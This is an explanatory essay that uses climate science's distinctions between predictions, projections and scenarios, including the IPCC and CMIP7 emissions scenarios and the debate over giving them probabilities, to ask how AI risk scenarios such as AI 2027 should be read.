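# Should AI Risk Scenarios Be Read as Predictions, Projections or Explorations?

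## What separates a prediction, a projection and a scenario?

The same sentence about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) can often be a prediction, a projection or part of a scenario. A forecaster may write "AI systems automate AI research in 2027" as a prediction, meaning that it will happen. A modeller may write it as a projection, meaning that it would happen if some input, such as the computing power available to AI companies, took a given course. It may also be the opening line of a scenario, which is a coherent description of how the future could develop from stated assumptions. Climate scientists have long used separate names for the three because governments base plans on their work and need to know which kind of statement they are reading.

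Each reading of the sentence can be wrong in a different way. As a prediction, it is false if people are still doing the research when 2027 ends. Somebody has to define "automate" beforehand, or people will end up arguing about the definition. If the forecaster says "30 per cent" instead of "will", no single outcome can prove the number wrong, but a long record of such forecasts can, because about three in ten of those events should happen.

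Read as a projection, the sentence claims only what will happen if its assumptions hold. Suppose the modeller assumed that computing power for AI would double in 2027, but a blockade then cut off the supply of chips. Nothing that happened that year would count against the projection, because its assumption failed. It would be wrong only if computing power did double and the automation did not follow.

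If the sentence opens a scenario, it cannot fail in either of these ways. A critic can still object that the story contradicts itself, for instance if its companies run more automated researchers than their chips could support. The critic can also object that nothing like the story could happen, or that it doesn't help anyone plan.

AI risk scenarios are accounts of how advanced AI could come to cause serious harm, through accident, misuse or a loss of human control, and sometimes of how people avert it. Some are narratives with dated events, written by a few people, such as AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. Others are sets of contrasting futures, such as those the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UK government have drawn up for policymakers. Safety researchers, company staff, journalists and worried members of the public also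 read them, and these readers want different things. An official testing a plan needs to know what could happen, while someone deciding whether to start seven years of radiology training would rather know what will happen.

### The definitions in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has the most carefully worked-out vocabulary for distinguishing these terms. It does no research of its own but reviews the published literature in three working groups, one on the physical climate, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions. It finished its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) in 2023.

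Much of that literature combines emissions scenarios with climate models. An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas and other pollution people might release over the coming decades, given stated assumptions about population, economic growth, technology, energy and land use. A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land would respond. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* explains that the largest models solve equations for the laws of physics on a three-dimensional grid and use approximations for clouds and other processes too small for the grid.

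The glossary to the physical-science volume of the IPCC's AR6 defines a climate prediction, or climate forecast, as the result of an attempt to produce "an estimate of the actual evolution of the climate in the future". A prediction starts from a particular state of the climate system and is usually probabilistic. A climate projection is the "simulated response of the climate system to a scenario of future emissions", or of greenhouse gas concentrations or changes in land use. It differs from a prediction because it depends on that scenario, and hence on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realised".

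The same glossary defines a scenario as "a plausible description of how the future may develop", based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. The IPCC adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Its *Annex I Glossary* to the shorter Synthesis Report repeats the warning, but that glossary's selection of key terms omits "projection", the word for what modellers produce from a scenario.

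Calling a course of events "plausible" means judging that its probability is more than negligible. So even a scenario involves a weak claim about probability, but without a number or a ranking against the other scenarios in the set.

The IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, written for researchers who use the centre's climate data, gives an older, blunter rule. A projection becomes a forecast or prediction once someone labels it "most likely". The model run can stay exactly the same, but the publisher now vouches for the inputs as well as for the response to them. A publisher can arguably do this without using the words "most likely", as when a ministry publishes five projections and budgets for one of them, which indicates the future it expects.

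Not everyone uses the terms this way. The IPCC Data Distribution Centre notes that in general usage "projection" can mean any description of the future and the path to it. In the *climate prediction* entry of the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, "projection" is the common word for longer-range predictions with more uncertainty and less detail. That makes the difference one of degree, which seems a poor guide for AI. What matters is whether the statement depends on a condition. "AI will transform the economy this century" is vague, but it is still a prediction because it leaves no condition open. A projection does depend on a condition, even if its figures are exact to two decimal places.

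### The formula that links them

Let Y be an outcome, such as warming of more than 2°C by 2100, or the automation of AI research by the end of 2027, and let S be a scenario. A prediction gives P(Y), the unconditional probability of the outcome. A projection gives P(Y | S), the probability of the outcome given the scenario. The scenario itself specifies only S, and someone still has to work out what follows for Y.

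If S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ cover every possible course of the inputs, and no two of them can both occur, then the law of total probability gives

P(Y) = P(Y | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(Y | S₂) × P(S₂) + … + P(Y | Sₙ) × P(Sₙ)

or, more briefly, P(Y) is the sum of P(Y | S) × P(S) over all the scenarios. To get from projections to a prediction, one has to say how probable each scenario is.

Two readers can accept the same projections and still make very different predictions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are three possible courses for the computing power available to AI developers: it keeps growing at its recent pace, it grows slowly, or governments halt the largest projects. A modeller projects a 50 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027 given fast growth, 10 per cent given slow growth and zero given a halt. A reader who gives the three courses probabilities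 of 60, 30 and 10 per cent arrives at 0.30 + 0.03 + 0, or 33 per cent. A reader who gives them 20, 50 and 30 per cent arrives at 0.10 + 0.05 + 0, or 15 per cent, less than half the first reader's figure.

In the same example, the projection for the most likely scenario differs from the prediction. The first reader thinks fast growth is most likely, and the projection for fast growth is 50 per cent. But that reader's prediction is 33 per cent, because it also accounts for the 40 per cent chance that growth will not be fast. Treating the projection for the most likely scenario as a prediction is safe only if that scenario is nearly certain, or if the others lead to much the same result.

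Climate scientists publish detailed estimates of P(Y | S). Under an intermediate scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions stay around current levels until mid-century, the IPCC's best estimate is about 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, relative to 1850–1900. Under its lowest main scenario, in which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around mid-century, warming in 2100 is roughly 1.5°C. The IPCC generally does not estimate P(S) for the scenarios it assesses, although it does report that the likelihood of the very highest emissions is considered low. Whether it should do more to assign likelihoods to scenarios has long been disputed.

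The formula is also technically hard to apply, because the IPCC's scenarios are examples chosen to span a plausible range and do not cover every possible future. The probability that emissions will follow any one of these curves exactly is practically zero, so anyone who wants to use the formula must first treat each curve as representing a group of similar futures and then decide where one group ends and the next begins.

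### Why weather gets a prediction and 2100 a projection

Forecasters predict next week's weather, but climate scientists only project the climate of 2100. The greater uncertainty of a more distant date explains this difference only partly, at best.

A weather forecast depends mainly on its starting conditions. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning a very small difference in its state today can grow into a large difference later. Measurements of today's state always contain some error, and that error grows as the forecast runs. After about two weeks, according to the University of Toronto's *Climate Basics*, the forecast is no longer related to the actual weather.

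Climate models estimate long-term averages rather than the weather on a particular day. Climate.gov's *Why should I trust scientists' climate projections for 50 or 100 years* gives the example of estimating Chicago's average August high over the 2030s, rather than its high on 15 August 2035. Such an average depends little on today's weather and much more on what modellers call boundary conditions, such as the position of the continents, the height of the mountains, the Earth's orbit and the composition of the atmosphere. Iowa State University's *Initial Conditions and Boundary Conditions* page compares this to dropping balls through a board of pegs. After enough bounces, the spread of places where the balls land depends only on where the pegs are, not on where the balls started. Adding greenhouse gas to the air is like moving some of the pegs. The change would be visible in the pattern of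 many balls, though it might not be visible in the path of one.

The climate of 2100 has to be projected rather than predicted because future emissions depend on decisions that people have not yet made. If somebody knew what those emissions would be, a good model could in principle predict the climate averages. The IPCC treats this "scenario uncertainty" as different in kind from ignorance about the physics, since it comes from societies' choices. Modellers therefore include assumptions about those choices in S and publish what follows.

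Climate scientists can leave S out over a short enough period. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, issues climate predictions for the next five years, which the UK's Met Office assembles from the work of 13 institutes. According to the WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026), there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one year between 2026 and 2030 will be more than 1.5°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, and a chance of less than 1 per cent that any will exceed 2°C. The WMO can give these figures without an emissions scenario because any emissions path that people seriously expect would produce nearly the same global temperature over five years. In the formula, P(Y | S) is then almost equal for every S, so the weight given to each scenario makes almost no difference.

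The choice of scenario matters more as projections extend further ahead. For 2041–2060, the IPCC found that the slowest-warming simulation under its highest emissions scenario warmed less than the fastest-warming simulation under its lowest. By the last decades of the century, the choice of scenario is the largest source of uncertainty about global temperature. For rainfall in a particular region, however, differences between models are often a larger source even then. Whether a forecaster can leave out the "if" therefore depends on how strongly human choices affect the outcome over the period, and the number of years is only a rough guide to that. A government can restrict chip sales within weeks, so a statement about AI in 2027 may need its condition more than the WMO's statement about 2030 does, even though 2027 is sooner.

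A projection usually depends on more conditions than are stated. Climate modellers do not normally include the uncertainty about future volcanic eruptions or changes in the sun, so a projection for a given emissions scenario also assumes no great surprise from either. Similarly, an AI projection whose only stated condition is computing power rests on unstated assumptions about wars and recessions.

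### Three jobs for a scenario

Scenarios also differ in purpose. IPBES's *Scenarios*, a guide by the intergovernmental body that does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate, sorts them on that basis. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and trace where several possible courses of the forces driving change would lead. IPBES recommends them for the early stage of policy, when officials are still working out what the problems are and the driving forces are hard to predict. For AI, an exploratory set might contain one future in which progress stalls, one in which a single company pulls far ahead and one in which anyone can download powerful models for free.

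In a target-seeking scenario, the writers first fix a goal and then, as IPBES describes it, look for different pathways to it, for instance by working backwards from the end. For AI, they might start from a 2035 in which every advanced system is under reliable human control, and work out what governments and companies must have done by 2030 to bring that about. The writers choose this outcome at the start and may privately think it improbable, so the scenario isn't evidence that they are optimistic.

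A baseline scenario, which the IPCC also calls a "reference scenario", is a point of comparison. A modeller needs a run without a carbon tax to find out what the tax would achieve. In climate research, the baseline often assumes no climate policy, or only the policies in force when the study began. An AI baseline might assume no regulation beyond existing laws.

Strictly speaking, exploration is a way of using scenarios, not a type of document. It means finding out what could happen and how plans would fare, without claiming how likely each scenario is. For example, climate modellers can use an emissions scenario to produce a projection, while a city's engineers can use the same scenario to check whether their flood defences would hold, without asking how probable it is.

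Baselines are the scenarios that readers most easily mistake for forecasts, because "what happens if nobody does anything new" sounds like "what will happen". The phrase "business as usual" has added to the confusion, and the IPCC notes that researchers now use it less. In AR6, the two main scenarios without climate policy assume a carbon price of zero, although many countries already have climate policies. The IPCC therefore describes them as counterfactuals, with less climate policy than there would be if existing policies continued. A reader who treats such a baseline as the expected future is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that governments will repeal their existing climate policies.

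## How are the scenarios in IPCC reports made?

The IPCC has relied on emissions scenarios since its first report in 1990. Specialists in energy, economics and land use write the scenarios, and climate modellers use them to make climate projections. Researchers who study floods, harvests or disease then start from those projections.

### From the first set to the SSPs

In 1989, an expert group working for the IPCC developed four scenarios solely as inputs for climate models, according to the chapter "Scenarios" in *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022, edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme). Six more followed in 1992, the first global scenarios to cover the full range of greenhouse gases. At the IPCC's request, none of these included additional climate policy. Researchers were explicitly advised to use the whole range of scenarios, but many used a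 single high-emission one, IS92a, as their baseline.

The IPCC published the next set in 2000, in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. A team of about 50 authors began with four storylines, the qualitative narratives on which the numbers were based. In A1, economies grow very fast, new technology spreads quickly and poor regions catch up with rich ones. In A2, regions are self-reliant, growth is slower and the population keeps rising. B1 has the same population as A1, but its economy shifts towards services and clean technology. In B2, people look for local solutions and growth is moderate.

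Six modelling teams then turned the four storylines into 40 scenarios. In 26, the teams used common assumptions about population and economic output, so most of the remaining differences came from the models. In the other 14, they tried different readings of the same stories. One storyline can evidently produce many different emissions curves. Climate modellers could not run all 40 scenarios, so the IPCC writing team chose one "marker" for each storyline, and later added two more scenarios to show different energy technologies within A1. The team picked markers based on how well they reflected the storyline and on features of the models. It stressed that a marker was no more likely than any other scenario.

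In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios and handed the work to the research community, keeping only a facilitating role. Researchers founded the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) to coordinate the work. Integrated assessment models are computer models that link the economy, energy and land use to produce emissions pathways. The change in who made the scenarios was limited, because two of the consortium's three founders had helped write the 2000 report.

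The community began by choosing four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) from published scenarios. Each is named after the radiative forcing it leads to (2.6, 4.5, 6 or 8.5 watts per square metre), which is roughly how much extra energy the planet takes in. Each came from a different model, with its own assumptions about society. The community started with pathways to save time, so that climate modellers could use them while other researchers were still working out what kinds of society might lead to them.

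Those societies became the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), each of which combines a narrative with figures for variables such as population and economic growth. They describe how the world might develop without climate change or climate policy. Modellers then add policy, usually as a carbon price, until emissions are low enough to meet a chosen level of forcing. From the combinations of five pathways and seven forcing levels, researchers chose eight for the climate model runs behind AR6. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines the fifth pathway, in which fossil fuels power economic growth, with a forcing of 8.5.

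### How researchers made the 2026 set

The newest scenarios belong to the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments to compare results. One branch of the project, ScenarioMIP, designs the experiments about the future. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) set out the design in April 2026. The finished scenarios will feed into the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report.

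Work began in June 2023 with a three-day workshop in Reading, England, for 78 people, about half of them online. The largest climate models are so expensive to run that the group could afford only a handful of scenarios, and those few had to serve climate science, impact research and policy all at once. The designers settled on four principles:

- Each scenario should be internally consistent, but it is only an illustration, since many different societies could produce similar emissions.
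- The set should span a wide range of emissions, all of it plausible.
- Climate models should, where possible, start from emissions of carbon dioxide and not from its concentration in the air.
- The scenarios should run to 2100, with simpler extensions to 2500.

Outsiders had several chances to object. The team held two webinars in September 2023, sent a draft to about 80 advisers late that year and opened another draft to comments from anyone in May 2024. The journal then published the reviewers' comments and the replies. At least one objection changed the design considerably. Nathan Gillett, a climate scientist, wrote in the public review of *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that some of the extensions beyond 2100 were obviously implausible, and asked how anyone could defend a coastal protection plan based on them. In the most extreme extension,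 the world removed around 6,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to about 150 years of emissions at today's rate. The team replaced it with a milder version.

For each scenario, the designers wrote a short storyline and a rule for its emissions, and teams of integrated assessment modellers turned these into numbers. The teams took most of their assumptions about society from the SSPs, with population and economic figures updated in 2024. *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* (Kikstra, Högner and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven teams produced about 90 candidate scenarios. After discussing the choice with CMIP representatives and likely users, the organisers picked one marker run for each of the seven final scenarios, each from a different team.

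The next step is harmonisation. Integrated assessment models do not all start from the same figures for recent emissions, so their raw emissions pathways do not quite match the historical record or each other. Kikstra and colleagues compiled one set of historical data, adjusted every pathway to match it in 2023 and spread the emissions over a map of the world. They also ran the pathways through simple climate models, which take a fraction of the computing time of full climate models, to get a first estimate of the warming.

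Modellers run the large climate models only after this. In earlier rounds, they gave every model the same concentrations of carbon dioxide. In CMIP7, a model that can simulate the carbon cycle receives emissions instead and calculates how much carbon the oceans, soils and plants absorb. The results will vary more between models, which is an improvement, because scientists are unsure how much carbon nature will keep absorbing. Van Vuuren and colleagues also ask for at least five runs of each scenario from slightly different starting conditions, to separate the effect of emissions from natural variation.

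In the last step, impact researchers convert the coarse output of the climate models to local scale, correct its known biases and combine it with data on population, income or land use. They don't have to keep the original scenario's assumptions about society. A study of flood damage can take the climate from one scenario and assume a richer or poorer population, as long as global emissions would be much the same.

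All this takes years. In CMIP6, the previous round, the first emissions runs were in 2015 and the last climate runs were in 2020, so several of the "future" years in the scenarios had passed before many impact researchers could begin. The new round has been faster, though slower than its organisers hoped. The workshop report *Pathways to next generation scenarios for CMIP7* (van Vuuren, Tebaldi and O'Neill, 2023) gave an optimistic timetable, which it called "very aggressive", with climate runs starting in mid-2025. The first runs took place in spring 2026, and the team released the emissions data to the public on 1 September. AI scenarios made on this schedule would have been designed a few months after the release of GPT-4 and would only now be reaching the people meant to plan with them.

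### The seven scenarios

The table gives the rule for each scenario, the SSP and model behind its marker run, and the warming in 2100 relative to 1850–1900. The warming figures come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), which ran the final emissions through a simple climate model called FaIR. The first number is the median, and the range in brackets covers 90 per cent of the model's results.

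| Scenario | Rule | SSP and model | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Emissions as high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | SSP3, GCAM | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP5, WITCH | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies frozen as of 2025 | SSP2, IMAGE | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP2, COFFEE | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
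| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C, without returning to 1.5°C this century | SSP2, MESSAGE | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Back to 1.5°C by 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | SSP1, REMIND | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a larger overshoot, by removing more CO₂ than people emit | SSP2, AIM | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

To make emissions "as high as plausible", the modelling teams needed a story about how things could go wrong. In High, nationalism and regional conflict make climate a lower priority, international cooperation collapses and governments abandon their existing climate policies. The price of solar and wind power might also stop falling, perhaps because the materials become scarce. The teams checked that there would be enough fuel, and found that the world in High burns much more coal, oil and gas than its known reserves, but less than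 geologists think exists in total. They also found that SSP5, with its rapid growth, could lead to similar emissions. They preferred SSP3 because its fragmented world would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying severe risks.

The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments are implementing, so it leaves out national pledges and net-zero targets unless a policy backs them. As a result, countries do not meet their 2030 pledges in this scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it is not a "most likely" scenario, and there is no obvious reason to expect governments to leave climate policy unchanged for 75 years.

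The Very Low scenario is meant to be "as low as plausible", so it limits how fast policy and technology can change. Up to 2030, the modellers based the pace on how quickly both could realistically move, given what governments have promised. After 2030, they let policy accelerate within the limits of what industry could build. Even so, warming in the scenario peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century. The designers regard some overshoot of 1.5°C as now unavoidable.

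High, Medium and the two scenarios that branch off from them are exploratory. Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative are target-seeking, and their target is a temperature limit. Readers could easily miss this difference when all seven are plotted on one graph.

The medians run from about 1.6°C to 3.3°C. Hausfather ran the previous generation of scenarios through the same model and got 1.5°C to 4.7°C. The bottom of the range has risen because the older low scenarios assumed emissions would start falling after 2020, and they did not. The top has fallen because the highest emissions pathways, SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor RCP8.5, have been retired. The April paper gave a range of about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C, but those figures were illustrative and based on preliminary runs. Roger Pielke Jr., a frequent critic of high-emission scenarios, calculates that total emissions in the High scenario fell by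 about a fifth between that version and the final one. The large climate models may still give different temperatures from FaIR.

The range "1.6°C to 3.3°C" covers the middle estimates of warming for seven chosen courses of emissions. It leaves out uncertainty about how the climate responds, so it is not the full range of warming that scientists now think possible. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes that warming under High could still pass 4°C by 2100. The designers also accept that the real future may fall outside their set of scenarios. They gave the scenarios no probabilities, though they expect High and Very Low to be less likely than those in between.

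### Names, baselines and the missing damage

The new names describe only emissions, for two reasons. First, labels such as SSP5-8.5 had misled people by suggesting that a certain level of warming belonged to a certain kind of society, when quite different societies could produce the same emissions. Second, nobody knows the warming until the climate models have run, and even then it is a range. A name like "High" identifies S without specifying Y, as the name of a scenario should. Medium ends the century slightly warmer than High-to-Low, because temperature depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide released over the decades, not on the rate at the end.

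The low scenarios fit this scheme less neatly because their rules include temperature limits. The designers used simple climate models to find emissions that should meet each limit. If the larger models project more warming, the emissions will stay the same and the scenario will exceed its limit.

ScenarioMIP also dropped the no-policy baselines of earlier sets. At the Reading workshop, most participants wanted only plausible scenarios and preferred to leave counterfactual worlds to other studies. A world with no climate policy is now counterfactual, since governments would have to repeal the policies they have. The High scenario describes that repeal, so it is a claim about what could happen. Researchers can still use a simple climate model to estimate how much warming past policies have prevented.

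The set still includes another kind of baseline, the Medium scenario, which van Vuuren and colleagues recommend as a benchmark for measuring the effect of new policies.

None of the seven scenarios includes the effects of its own warming on harvests, energy use or economic growth. The integrated assessment teams left these effects out for two reasons. Impact researchers will estimate the damage later from the climate model runs, so including it in the scenarios would count it twice. The integrated assessment models also cover only some kinds of damage, and including only those would be somewhat arbitrary.

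The designers judge the scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate damage does not feed back on society, and they acknowledge that this matters most for High. A world more than 3°C warmer might be too poor or too disrupted to burn as much fuel as High requires, or might have changed its policies long before. When a reviewer, Jean-François Lamarque, asked whether the team had ignored earlier criticism of extreme scenarios, the team conceded in the public review that the objection about economic damage "remains unaddressed". The assumption is also not applied entirely consistently, because in the storylines for High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low, visible climate damage helps persuade governments to act but does not harm their economies.

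### Do a few models decide which futures count?

Critics of integrated assessment models object that a small group of modellers defines what policymakers regard as possible. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report referred to about 30 such models, most of them from Europe, the United States and Japan. Of the seven models that produced the new marker scenarios, only COFFEE, from Brazil, comes from outside those places. IMAGE, which produced the Medium scenario, was also one of the two models used for the 1990 scenarios.

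The *Critical Assessment* chapter describes features that the models share. Many calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. The models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and they hardly cover futures without economic growth. They are also so complex that even experts struggle to see why a model produced a particular result.

Carbon removal is the critics' main example. Many models discount future costs, so removing carbon late in the century looks cheaper than cutting emissions now. Scenarios that met the 2°C goal came to rely heavily on burning plant matter for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Because the technology appeared in so many scenarios, it began to look unavoidable, although nobody had built it at scale. The new set also relies on removal. By Hausfather's figures, even Very Low includes removing 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2150,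 and Low-to-Negative includes removing 2,360 billion, about 60 years of today's emissions.

The modellers reply that ScenarioMIP only has to supply climate models with emissions and land-use data. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the climate models give much the same result whichever country emits it. The modellers agree that fairness and lifestyle matter, but say other studies can explore them with the same climate runs. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage other teams to try different models and values. They add that low-emissions scenarios without carbon removal are becoming harder to design because emissions have yet to fall.

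That is a good answer to the complaint about which countries cut their emissions, but a weaker one to the complaint about carbon removal. Gillett pointed out that a different discount rate, or less land for energy crops, could change the path of global emissions and so the climate. He added that policymakers take a message from the choice of scenarios whether or not the designers intend one. The authors partly agreed and added a passage on the models' assumptions about discounting and fairness.

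The consortium has also invited a wider range of work for the next IPCC report. IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* particularly encourages scenarios about equity and about societies that depart from the middle of the road. It accepts scenarios from several kinds of model besides integrated assessment models, but all must be formal and quantitative, so the collection excludes futures that nobody can yet express in equations.

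## Should emissions scenarios carry probabilities?

The seven scenarios of 2026 come without probabilities, as did the 40 scenarios of 2000. In the IPCC's summary, the team behind the 2000 set called all its scenario groups "equally sound" and named no best guess. Within a year, researchers were arguing in the journal *Nature* about the decision not to assign probabilities, and they still haven't settled the argument.

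The team had seen many researchers use a single scenario from the 1992 set, IS92a, as their baseline. A 1994 IPCC review found that IS92a was central in some respects, such as world population and carbon dioxide emissions, but that some of its regional assumptions were well away from the middle of the published literature. The reviewers concluded that a central scenario need not be the most likely one, and that they had no objective way to judge how likely any scenario was.

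The IPCC's 2001 assessment made this a general rule. It argued that probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" to a scenario's driving assumptions, or to large shifts in how societies work, because the distant future is indeterminate. It said governments should consider several baselines and choose policies that do not depend on one view of where the world is heading.

### What happens when experts give no weights

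Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected to the omission of probabilities in a 2001 *Nature* commentary, "What is 'dangerous' climate change?" According to van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, Schneider argued that policymakers cannot assess the risk from climate change without probabilities. If experts don't provide them, users will make up their own, and although both sets would be subjective, the experts are better placed to judge. Summarising this position, the IPCC (2007) added that experts can use established techniques to control the known biases in such judgements, while decision-makers guessing for themselves usually do not.

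An invented example shows how much the weights can change a risk estimate. Suppose a town's chance of a disastrous flood this century is 1 per cent under a low-emissions scenario, 10 per cent under a middle one and 40 per cent under a high one. One engineer reads that the scenarios are equally sound, gives each the same weight, and gets (1 + 10 + 40) ÷ 3, or 17 per cent. A second engineer gives them weights of 60, 35 and 5 per cent, and gets 0.6 + 3.5 + 2.0, or about 6 per cent.

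If the town's rule is to build a sea wall whenever the risk is above 10 per cent, the first engineer would recommend building it and the second would not. They may not realise that they disagree only about the weights, because neither has had to write them down.

The second engineer's answer is also sensitive to the choice of weights. The high scenario has only 5 per cent of the weight but accounts for a third of the total risk. Moving five points of weight from the low scenario to the high one raises the answer from 6 to 8 per cent, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a 5 per cent chance of high emissions from a 10 per cent chance.

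Later in 2001, Pittock, Jones and Mitchell took Schneider's side in a letter to *Nature* called "Probabilities will help us plan for climate change". Scenarios without probabilities are hard for planners to use, because a town building a flood wall has to choose a single height. Researchers have tried to help by estimating the chance of crossing a critical threshold for wheat yields, coral bleaching or water supply.

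However, the weights given to emissions scenarios do not always decide the result. The IPCC cites a study of low flows in the River Thames that combined several sources of uncertainty and found that differences between climate models mattered most. A water company using that study would learn more from better climate models than from debating P(S).

### Are social choices different from physics?

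Grubler and Nakicenovic, two members of the emissions team, replied in July 2001. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wrote that scientists should "research all the potential outcomes, not try to guess which is likeliest". They argued that social systems, which largely determine emissions, differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study, and that a probability made up in ignorance would hide the uncertainty behind what looks like expert opinion.

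Schneider did not accept the distinction. Scientists in both the natural and social sciences often have to estimate probabilities for things they cannot measure, such as the climate of 2100.

Evidence can help more, though, with estimating climate sensitivity than with estimating future emissions. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a property of the Earth, and researchers can narrow down its value by comparing models with past temperatures. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes one such estimate, based on temperatures since 1856. It finds the same approach less convincing for the social forces behind emissions, which change over time and depend on one another. The 20th century differed in important ways from the 19th, so policymakers have reason to expect the 21st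 to differ from the 20th.

Lempert and colleagues call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its inputs are or how to value the results. They warn that probabilities produced in these conditions may be inaccurate and lead governments to prepare for too few futures. They also expect policymakers to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their values. That worry is fair, but it applies at least as much to probabilities policymakers invent on their own. Lempert and colleagues propose instead to start with the available policies and look for the futures in which each would fail, which requires far fewer probabilities.

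Whether someone needs P(S) depends partly on whether they can influence S. For governments negotiating a climate treaty, a probability of high emissions is partly a guess about their own decision. They need the projections, which show what each choice would lead to. The engineer with the sea wall can influence neither world emissions nor the physics of clouds, and the town has to plan for both. An AI company deciding whether to train a larger model gains little from an estimate of how likely it is to do so, but a hospital that will have to deal with the result might want one.

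### Forecasts that change what they describe

Grubler and Nakicenovic's distinction is most persuasive on reflexivity, which means that people react to a forecast and so change what it describes. A forecast does not change a hurricane's path, but governments read IPCC reports and can change emissions in response, and the IPCC writes the reports partly in the hope that governments will act.

Patt and Dessai (2005), in *Communicating uncertainty*, separate uncertainty about human reactions from two other kinds. Scientists can quantify gaps in their knowledge, such as the value of climate sensitivity, by asking experts or by running a model many times with different settings. They can also quantify the chaos in the climate, within limits, by running a model from slightly different starting points. Patt and Dessai think that no meaningful number is possible for human reactions and that researchers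 have to use scenarios. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, likewise call reflexive behaviour "largely intractable in the context of prediction".

This may be too strong, at least in principle, because a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose high emissions would have a 60 per cent chance if the IPCC published no figure, and every 10 points in a published figure would frighten governments into lowering that chance by 5 points. Publishing 60 per cent would lower the chance to 30 per cent, making the forecast wrong, but publishing 40 per cent would lower it by 20 points to 40 per cent, as forecast.

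But the IPCC would have to know how strongly governments would react, and nobody does. A high figure could even raise emissions, if it persuaded governments that cutting them was hopeless. So reflexivity is a good reason to distrust a precise probability for emissions in 2100, but a weaker reason to give no probability at all, since a forecaster who is unsure of the reaction can give a wider range. Reflexivity hardly matters for a forecast that few people will read.

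Scenarios can influence the future they describe even when their writers leave out probabilities. Large-scale carbon removal came to look inevitable because it appeared in so many scenarios, although none of them had a probability attached.

### Thirty-five scenarios with equal weights

Two weeks after Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply, *Science* published Wigley and Raper's *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. The two climate scientists agreed with Schneider's warning, but their paper was an example of what he had warned about. The IPCC had just projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. Wigley and Raper thought such a range could mislead readers unless it came with probabilities, so they set out to estimate them.

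They considered five sources of uncertainty: emissions, climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle, the effect of pollution particles and the rate at which heat mixes into the ocean. For the last four, they based probability distributions on published estimates, dividing the one for climate sensitivity into 25 equally probable slices and each of the other three into five. For emissions, they used 35 scenarios from the 2000 report and assumed all were equally likely, since the IPCC had given no likelihoods. They then ran a simple climate model for every combination, 109,375 runs in all.

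Ninety per cent of the results fell between 1.7 and 4.9°C, with a median of about 3.1°C. Only 0.6 per cent were above the IPCC's upper limit of 5.8°C, and 1.7 per cent were below its lower limit of 1.4°C. The ends of the IPCC's range are improbable partly because several factors have to be extreme in the same direction. Warming of 5.8°C would require both very high emissions and a very sensitive climate.

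The step from "equally sound" to "equally likely" is weak, because "equally sound" describes how well the team built its scenarios. A novelist might write three equally convincing endings to a book without believing that each would happen a third of the time in real life. The IPCC declined to rank the scenarios, which is different from judging them equally likely.

Equal weights also make the answer depend on how many scenarios of each kind modellers happened to produce. Suppose a second team in the flood example had published another version of the high scenario, with the same 40 per cent risk. Equal weights would then give (1 + 10 + 40 + 40) ÷ 4, or 23 per cent instead of 17. The town's estimated risk would rise by a third only because a second team had published a similar scenario. The 35 scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures, and Wigley and Raper noted that weighting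 them equally produced a rather uneven spread of radiative forcing.

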